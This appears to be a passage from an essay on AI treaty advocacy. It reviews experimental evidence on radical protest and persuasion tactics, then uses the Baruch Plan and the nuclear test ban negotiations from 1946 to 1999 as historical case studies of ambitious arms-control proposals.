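*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest experiment on climate protest, in which 8,001 French adults responded to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme protests lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and these losses grew as the protests became more extreme. A more moderate climate group did not benefit.

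Other researchers have found narrower damage. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint put people off the activists, but the researchers found no sign of harm to the wider cause. A survey experiment by Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests without changing their minds much about the activists' goals. The French sample was many times larger than the Australian and British ones, which made a small loss of support easier to detect. That is a reason to take the harm to policies seriously.

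Mayrhofer and his co-authors suggest that the results differ because most of the negative ones come from laboratory experiments with fictional groups, which capture people's annoyance on first hearing of a protest. Studies of real groups, which the public has usually heard of many times, tend to find neutral or positive effects. In a British trial reported in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, 2,573 people each read a genuine news article about a disruptive protest and 649 read none. Those who read an article were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue.

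### Asking for too much, then for less

Supporters of bold demands sometimes also argue that a government that refuses a ban may feel obliged to grant something smaller. Psychologists call this technique "door in the face". In the original experiment, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, researchers asked students on campus to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to counsel delinquents every week for at least two years. All of them refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

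The finding has held up better than many from that period. Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and reported in 2021 that people again agreed to the smaller request more often after refusing the larger one. In 1998, O'Keefe and Hale reviewed the experiments done so far and found that the average effect was small, but stronger when the second request came straight away, from the same person and for a good cause.

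Those conditions make the door-in-the-face effect hard to apply to AI policy. In one of Cialdini's experiments, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request. Similarly, a minister who turned down PauseAI's request for a halt owes no concession to a think tank that then asks for reporting rules. A foreign ministry that proposed a ban and then accepted an inspection scheme would meet the conditions better. Even so, diplomats know this way of bargaining well and may discount the first proposal. Governments also have months to consult their lawyers and companies, while a student stopped on campus has a few seconds to answer.

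There is also good evidence for the opposite order. People who agree to a small request are often more likely to agree to a larger one later. Psychologists call this "foot in the door", and it resembles Hubinger's advice to start with small wins. Neither technique is a strong reason to choose one legislative strategy over another.

### Experiments on AI messages

Most experiments on AI risk have tested how people react to descriptions of danger, not to a proposed pause or ban. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages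 about human extinction came last.

Social Change Lab found much the same in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms from AI scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

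The extinction message ranked last in the American test, but the test had no group that saw no message, so it could not show whether hearing about extinction made people more or less willing to act. Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, did include such a group. Fearful and hopeful messages about extinction and catastrophe both raised support for AI regulation, and the hopeful ones raised it most. The fearful ones had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

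Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. The forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is weak evidence against the fear that alarming messages will undermine more modest AI laws.

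But a warning is different from a demand, and nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some people read a call for an AI pause or ban and everyone then rated a milder AI rule or the group proposing it. That experiment would measure the backlash that advocates argue about most, and it need not be expensive. In the fundraising pitch for its trial, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 for recruiting participants and told donors that there was virtually no research on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

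### When moderates have gained

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is the cases in which moderates did gain. *They're going too far* gives the clearest condition. In its experiment with 1,407 adults in Austria, the presence of radical climate activists raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals. Moderates who endorsed what the radicals had done gained nothing. The moderates in Simpson's study gained without disowning anyone, so distancing may not always be necessary, but it is the safer choice.

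Reactions to radical tactics can also depend on the audience. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested reactions to a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 people) and an American one against fracking (455 people). The moderates gained support in the British experiment. In the American one, the radicals lost support instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. The opposite reactions of left- and right-leaning readers in Germany also suggest that a movement can gain support among sympathisers while losing it among everyone else. However, party made no difference in Simpson's American experiments.

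These conditions are hard to meet for an AI treaty. The public would have to know of a separate moderate group, and Leicht argues that pause advocates have no moderate allies to help. If such a group exists and thinks a ban is a mistake, it can say so and perhaps benefit. But if it privately favours a ban, opposing one publicly would be what Leahy and Alfour call lying. The positive results also come overwhelmingly from radical methods, which most treaty advocates do not use and which carry the greatest risk of harming the cause.

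### From public opinion to government decisions

Even a real gain in public support may not change what governments do. The forum post reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, yet Britain's AI bill has stalled. In the United States, 80% of people told Gallup in October 2025 that they wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development, while the federal government was removing obstacles for the industry. The post also cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on US government policy.

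Trippenbach and colleagues attribute much of this to salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people care about. When few voters rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests mostly decide it, and AI ranked low in surveys in five countries in June 2025. The British trial with real news articles found that disruptive campaigns can raise an issue's salience, which is a better argument for them than the claim that they make moderates look reasonable. Letters and draft treaties may do much less. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots.

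*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It accepts that public concern does not automatically change policy, but argues that expert warnings about superintelligence led to rapid political action, including a May 2024 agreement to form an international network of AI safety institutes. The warnings probably helped, but an institute that tests models is far easier for a government to accept than a limit on building them, and several governments had their own reasons to want an institute.

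The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, students or online survey-takers. A formal diplomatic proposal goes to ministers and officials, who know the history of the subject, answer to colleagues and will probably meet the same advocates again. No comparable experiment has tested how they react to a radical demand, so the evidence has to come from past negotiations.

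## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, asked a new United Nations commission to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. The proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after the American delegate, Bernard Baruch. Ten of the commission's twelve members came to support it, but the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union, which did not.

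In 1944, two years before the Baruch Plan and before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime and Roosevelt suspected he was a security risk. Because the project was secret, hardly anyone could discuss policy for the bomb, which also ruled out anything like Kingdon's softening up. Serious drafting of a control plan began only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

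By 1946 a radical plan could get a hearing because the bomb was spectacular and a terrible war had discredited ordinary diplomacy. But the public was ambivalent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics and did much of the drafting. The consultants finished their report in under eight weeks.

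In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard for a ban on atomic weapons. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new kind of factory. Governments would also suspect one another of cheating, giving each a reason to cheat first.

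They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, and any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

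The authority would have no army to defend its plants. It would spread them among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants called this a strategic balance, meant to give every state warning of a breakdown and a fair chance to respond.

The report had two weak points. It relied partly on "denaturing", mixing nuclear fuel with another form of the same element so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised them for depending on it. The consultants also did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee said only that the plan required this at some stage.

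### What Baruch changed

Byrnes had tried to negotiate with Moscow in late 1945 without consulting several powerful members of Congress. They felt slighted, and they undermined him. Truman therefore wanted a delegate Congress would trust, and in March 1946 he chose Baruch, a financier with conservative friends. The appointment restored some of the administration's political capital at home. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and in return for serving he got the power to shape the policy.

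Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could each veto a penalty, so he proposed that no veto protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

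Acheson thought the fight over the veto was a mistake, as did the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted. Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that it was hard for him to compromise.

Baruch was also more definite about the order of events. The control system had to be working, with punishments in place, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the plan required it to reveal both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could get this information and then withdraw.

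Some accounts present the early survey of Soviet resources as one of Baruch's hawkish changes. But the consultants behind the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal plan had also wanted the international authority to start with raw materials, and Acheson's committee had explicitly kept open the option of making bombs in the meantime. The two American plans differed less on these points than admirers of the first tend to suggest.

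The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, responded to Baruch's speech by asking for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

### The Soviet answer and the deadlock

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal on 19 June, five days after Baruch spoke. It reversed the American order by putting disarmament first:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
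|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with a larger role for private mining | States |
| Response to a violation | Early warning, then action by other states | Set punishments, with no veto | Penalties under each state's own law, with the veto kept |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At an unspecified stage | After controls and punishments are in force | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

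The United States could not accept this, and historians believe Moscow did not expect it to. The Soviet position shifted a little under pressure. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Molotov asked to add permanent international inspection, under the Security Council, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed.

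The commission adopted its report, including Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council.) Neither state had a veto in the commission, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had one.

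The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and the talks continued. A Soviet directive drafted in November 1948 still rejected national production quotas unless they came with a ban on atomic weapons. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN disbanded the commission in 1952.

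### Whether a better offer could have passed

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative whether or not he wanted an agreement, because he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the weapons either.

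There were good reasons to doubt the Americans' sincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe find it unclear how committed Truman was to international control even in early 1946, and conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had lost hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start, though vanity and a wish to protect private industry could also explain his changes.

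American officials were also too confident to feel much urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, but it took four. Carl Shulman, commenting on Zaidi and Dafoe's study, pointed out that the Soviet economy's annual output was roughly 14 times the cost of the whole American project. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and secrecy was so tight that its military planners did not know this.

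Zaidi and Dafoe judge the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The hardest cause to remove was the conflict over inspection. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found the Soviet sites that American bombers would need to hit, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country anyway. Clearer thinking or more generous terms would probably not have saved the plan.

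The case that Baruch's amendments wrecked a deal is weak. Wallace disagreed at the time, at least about how much the terms mattered. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States, in which case the terms of the offer could have mattered a great deal. But this gives no reason to think that Stalin himself would have accepted the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

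All these judgements rest more on American records than on Soviet ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. They also list conditions that might have made a bargain possible. One is that the United States and the Soviet Union could have found a symmetrical deal more easily if they had been about equal in both conventional and nuclear forces. The two countries later reached rough nuclear parity, and signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972. By then each had thousands of warheads, so waiting had made an agreement easier to get but much less valuable.

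### What the failure cost

Both governments used the talks for propaganda. Baruch's team wanted to make sure the public blamed Moscow if the talks failed. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs while everyone else submitted to control, and Molotov attacked Baruch personally at the UN. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman had already lost bargaining power by committing the United States to international control in late 1945, before getting anything in return.

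People who wanted a war also used the plan to argue for one. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic facilities bombed. Others were arguing for preventive war without mentioning the plan.

Some of the strongest supporters of international control gave up, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations. Scientists who kept campaigning suffered personally for it. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin that called for international control, and a congressional committee denounced another physicist, Edward Condon, as a security risk.

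Most of this had causes other than the plan. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, four months before Baruch spoke, and quickly reduced public support for cooperation. Disputes over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe did further damage. Oppenheimer said he gave up because nobody could negotiate with the Soviet Union, which is different from saying that international control was a foolish idea.

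During 1946, scientists put far more effort into a domestic fight over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American atomic programme than into examining the international plan. They won civilian control, but had little energy left to respond when Truman handed the negotiations to Baruch.

### What reappeared in 1957 and 1968

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, in some ways resembles a small version of the authority proposed in 1946. It has an international technical staff, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and sends inspectors to nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept those inspections.

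The differences are at least as important. States or their companies own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the IAEA checks what they do with them. This is much closer to the system that Barnard and colleagues thought could not work than to the one they recommended. The punishments Baruch proposed disappeared too. The IAEA reports serious breaches to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. The 1968 treaty also lets five states keep their bombs for the time being, whereas both sides in 1946 had proposed getting rid of them all.

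The IAEA's resemblance to the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that its negotiators borrowed from the plan, because any attempt to control atomic energy would probably have needed inspectors and some international body. A 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, mentions the "much weaker" IAEA directly after the end of the commission, but this shows only which came first. Zaidi and Dafoe's history stops in 1951. Neither source traces a clause from the 1946 texts into the agency's statute, which would be needed to show that the plan shaped it.

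The detailed draft of the Baruch Plan is still in use eighty years after its defeat, if only as an example. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the reasons for its failure as lessons for the second round of strategic arms talks with Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, for example against proposals that lock in one country's lead, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea in 2024. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an AI treaty, cites the plan as evidence of how strongly states resist giving up sovereignty.

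### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** Stalin wanted a bomb, the United States would not give up its own first, and neither could accept the inspection that the other's terms required. Asking later in the 1940s would not have removed any of these obstacles.
2. **What grew afterwards?** The push left behind a serious technical design and drew a Soviet endorsement of permanent inspection, at least on paper. It did not win over the one government whose consent it needed. Its influence on the IAEA is plausible but unproven.
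3. **What costs followed?** Both sides became more attached to their positions, especially on the veto, and the UN's atomic forum was deadlocked for years. The deadlock did not stop governments from creating the IAEA or from negotiating over narrower measures such as a nuclear test ban.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** The Cold War accounts for the collapse of the talks without any help from Baruch. The spread of nuclear technology to more countries would have given governments a reason to set up an inspection agency even if nobody had proposed one in 1946.

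## The nuclear test ban, from the 1954 appeal to the 1999 Senate vote

The Baruch Plan would have put a whole industry under international control, but the next big push was only for an end to nuclear test explosions. It began after 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, put the bomb's force at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the explosion, known as fallout, reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew later died.

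A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, put a proposal to parliament. In the speech, *Stand-still Agreement*, he asked for a halt to test explosions, full publicity about what the weapons could do, private talks in a UN disarmament sub-committee, and pressure from countries that had no bombs. The important idea was to treat testing separately, so that tests could stop at once even if an agreement on making and stockpiling the weapons took much longer.

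The superpowers largely ignored the proposal, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission discussed it and agreed unanimously that the country should give up testing only in return for something equally valuable. They also asked for information on whether anyone could detect a violation. Detection became the central question for the next nine years. Nehru himself said in a speech that May, *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, that it was unclear how a strong speech in parliament would lead to a ban.

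India lost almost nothing by making the appeal. The same month, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in an awkward position. Foreign opinion clearly worried him, but the Bravo test could have produced that opinion without Nehru's appeal.

### Stevenson's campaign proposal, 1956

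Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent in the 1956 election, suggested a testing moratorium in April and made it a main theme of his campaign in October. According to Time, a crowd of 5,000 in Oakland, California, surprised Stevenson by cheering the proposal. Republicans attacked it. Vice President Richard Nixon called it "catastrophic nonsense", and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recruited prominent scientists to condemn it, as History News Network recounts. The Soviet premier then wrote to Eisenhower in favour of a moratorium and mentioned that certain prominent Americans agreed. Strauss thought the letter "a windfall", and the administration published it.

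Voters did not know that Eisenhower's advisers had recommended something similar. Steiner, in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, used declassified records to show that on 31 August the State Department had proposed a one-year halt to hydrogen bomb tests and other large tests. The Secretary of State had approved a draft announcement. The halt would not have disrupted the military's testing, because it planned no tests in the Pacific for well over a year. Eisenhower never acted on the proposal, and in October he told the public that a unilateral announcement would be foolish. Steiner concludes that Eisenhower was unwilling to champion Stevenson's idea, and that he would probably have announced a moratorium if Stevenson had kept quiet.

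If Steiner is right, an early push delayed what it asked for. But this is inferred partly from the fact that nobody seems to have mentioned the State Department's draft at a White House meeting on 11 September. The officials there agreed that any halt had to depend on inspection, and US policy still tied a test ban to wider disarmament. Either would have been a reason to drop the draft, whatever Stevenson said. Any delay was also short, since by mid-1957 the administration was offering to suspend tests for two years if the Soviet Union agreed to stop making material for bombs.

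Stevenson's reputation suffered more than the cause of a test ban did. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that people remembered the proposal as evidence that seeming soft is dangerous for a challenger. The proposal probably did not decide the election. Eisenhower was popular and had ended the Korean War, and the Suez and Hungarian crises rallied voters behind him in the last days, according to The Living Room Candidate's *1956 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson*. Sewell, in *The Political Perils of Cold War Foreign Relations*, blames Stevenson's advisers' broader preoccupation with foreign policy. The Federation of American Scientists reported in December that the campaign had brought testing to nationwide attention and that the public response had continued after the vote. The federation was not neutral, but it was well placed to notice whether interest had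 collapsed.

### The Conference of Experts and the moratorium

In 1958 the Soviet Union called for a joint moratorium and then, at the end of March, stopped testing on its own, which put Washington under heavy pressure. Before deciding on a moratorium, Eisenhower and British prime minister Harold Macmillan agreed with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to have scientists study whether a ban could be policed.

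The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. It considered air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. It concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. It did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to carry out some last tests, and treaty talks opened on 31 October.

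The talks soon stalled over the two questions the experts had left open. The Soviet Union wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that earthquakes and underground tests were much harder to tell apart than the experts had thought. Critics of the moratorium devised elaborate theories of how a country might cheat. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators nearly agreed to ban everything except small underground tests, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations worsened. Khrushchev, whose military wanted to test, ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

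This case bears on Carl Shulman's worry that an early pause makes a later one less likely. The rivals stopped testing for almost three years without a binding agreement, and the moratorium ended in a burst of tests. Yet they signed a treaty less than two years later, so the moratorium had not used up their willingness to stop. It may have increased that willingness by keeping negotiators in Geneva working on the problem, though by 1963 the leaders also had new reasons to want an agreement.

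### What the Cuban missile crisis added

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. Burr and Montford say it made both sides more eager for progress on a test ban, but it did not solve the inspection problem. The United States had first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Much the same fear had kept Stalin from accepting inspection under the Baruch Plan.

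The leaders avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and Khrushchev had refused. He changed his mind in late spring 1963. After secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June, talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

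The speed of those last three weeks is good evidence for Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before a policy window opens. The negotiators had a draft idea that all the governments knew, and they could rely on years of technical work showing that explosions above ground could be detected from a distance. Public fear of fallout gave the leaders a popular reason to ban those explosions. Early campaigners helped build that fear, and the political pressure behind the 1958 conference led fairly directly to the technical work.

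The same limited ban had been on offer since 1959, so none of this had been enough by itself. The missile crisis gave both leaders a stronger motive to reduce tension. More selfishly, Kennedy also hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to building a bomb, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing within the communist world. It is easier to imagine the crisis producing some other gesture of goodwill than the campaign winning a treaty in 1963 without the crisis.

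Kennedy then had to get the treaty through the Senate. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued for testing "in all environments", and the treaty would have failed if they had opposed it. Kennedy won their approval by accepting their conditions for continued testing and better monitoring. He also lobbied doubtful Republicans. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the two thirds it needed.

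### Whether the partial treaty delayed a full one

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it placated the public. Most people had objected to testing because of fallout, which contaminated milk and irradiated a fishing boat. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, governments could go on developing weapons without facing those protests. A full ban took another 33 years to negotiate.

The first part of this argument is well supported. Burr and Montford find that the treaty eased anxiety about fallout and helped make underground tests routine. This does not show that continued anxiety would have won a full ban. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a full ban was impossible in 1963 because the US and Soviet governments disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. Public alarm was already high in 1961 and 1962,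 but it had not persuaded Khrushchev to accept enough inspectors or the Pentagon to do without them.

The argument is more plausible for the years after 1963, when detection improved and officials faced less public pressure to use it. Even so, governments continued to consider a comprehensive ban. In July 1978 documents published by the National Security Archive, President Carter's Secretary of State and arms control director called such a ban central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

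Holding out for a full ban would also have risked more deaths from fallout. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The partial treaty stopped the superpowers from adding to that total, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. Even if the treaty weakened the campaign for a full ban, taking the early success was probably the right choice.

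### How the 1996 treaty got past the consensus rule

The end of the Cold War revived interest in a test ban. In 1992 Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on American tests, which later presidents extended. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously gave the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva a mandate to negotiate a complete ban, and talks began in January 1994.

The Conference decides by consensus. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that opposes nuclear weapons, describes how India and some other states withheld their consent in the summer of 1996. India objected, among other things, to the lack of any commitment to disarmament. Australia then took the finished text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3.

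This got the text adopted, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states with significant nuclear technology listed in an annex have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it indefinitely, so going around the consensus rule in Geneva had only postponed the problem of a single state's veto. Some negotiators had warned that the ratification requirement would endanger the treaty.

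### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats, and Jesse Helms, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until the administration submitted other agreements he wanted to consider first. For nearly two years neither side prepared seriously for a vote.

The most detailed account from the losing side is the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups lobbying for the treaty. In the summer of 1999 these groups and Senator Byron Dorgan, a Democrat, pressed harder for action. On 20 July all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings and a timely vote. They thought the public was on their side, and polls showed that 70% to 80% of Americans favoured the treaty.

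The treaty's supporters did not know that a Republican senator, Jon Kyl, was quietly collecting votes against it. By 14 September Kyl had 34, enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needed. Later that month the Democrats decided to propose a non-binding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by March 2000. They discussed the risk that the Republican leader, Trent Lott, might call a vote at short notice, and judged it small.

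Lott did exactly that, offering ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. When the Democrats refused, Helms told the Senate that their refusal astonished him after their "incessant grandstanding", according to the Congressional Record's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Lott raised the offer to 22 hours, as the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country* recounts, and the Democrats accepted on 1 October, against the advice of White House staff.

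The treaty's supporters accepted the offer of a vote partly because they had demanded one so loudly that they would have looked foolish refusing it. If the Senate did not vote in 1999, the presidential election would probably delay the treaty until mid-2001 or later. Senator Joseph Biden compared the choice to being murdered and asked, "do you want to die with no one knowing who shot you". Some Democrats also expected a defeat to embarrass the Republicans at the election.

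Clinton and his cabinet began lobbying in earnest, but most of the senators they needed had already committed themselves. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories testified that they could not guarantee the arsenal indefinitely without tests, and opponents used this testimony effectively. On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, asked for a postponement. That required unanimous consent, which Helms, Kyl and a few colleagues refused to give. The next day the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. The Democrats held 45 seats and needed at least 22 Republican votes if all 100 senators voted, but only four Republicans supported the treaty.

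Both sides were responsible for the timing, since the treaty's supporters insisted on a vote and its opponents chose the date once they knew they would win. The 62 signatures show that dozens of the senators who voted against the treaty would have preferred not to vote at all. Kimball thinks nobody will ever know whether a better campaign could have persuaded that Senate. The signatures do not prove that it could, because many of the Republicans who wanted a delay also opposed the treaty.

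### What the defeat did to ratification

The 1999 vote was the first time the Senate had rejected a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Lott and Helms argued that the vote released the United States from its duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The administration disagreed and kept the testing moratorium. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), from a US government information service, found that most Republican opponents also favoured the moratorium and thought the Senate could approve some test ban in future.

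The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes what happened after the 1999 vote. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he did not have the votes and put his effort into New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range weapons. The first Trump administration declined to ask for a second vote, and President Biden, who had helped to accept Lott's deal in 1999, never pushed for one. Russia revoked its own ratification in 2023 and presented the step as matching the American position.

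By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires had no ratification in force. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The Senate vote does not explain all nine cases. India had rejected the text three years earlier, and even with Senate approval the treaty would still not be in force without India, Pakistan and North Korea. American ratification might have drawn in China and would have removed Russia's excuse for withdrawing its own ratification, but that is only a reasonable guess.

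The ban has held surprisingly well without legal force. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The treaty's monitoring network already works better than its negotiators envisaged, Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). However, the treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020. The seismic data were inconclusive, and an on-site inspection might have settled whether the test took place.

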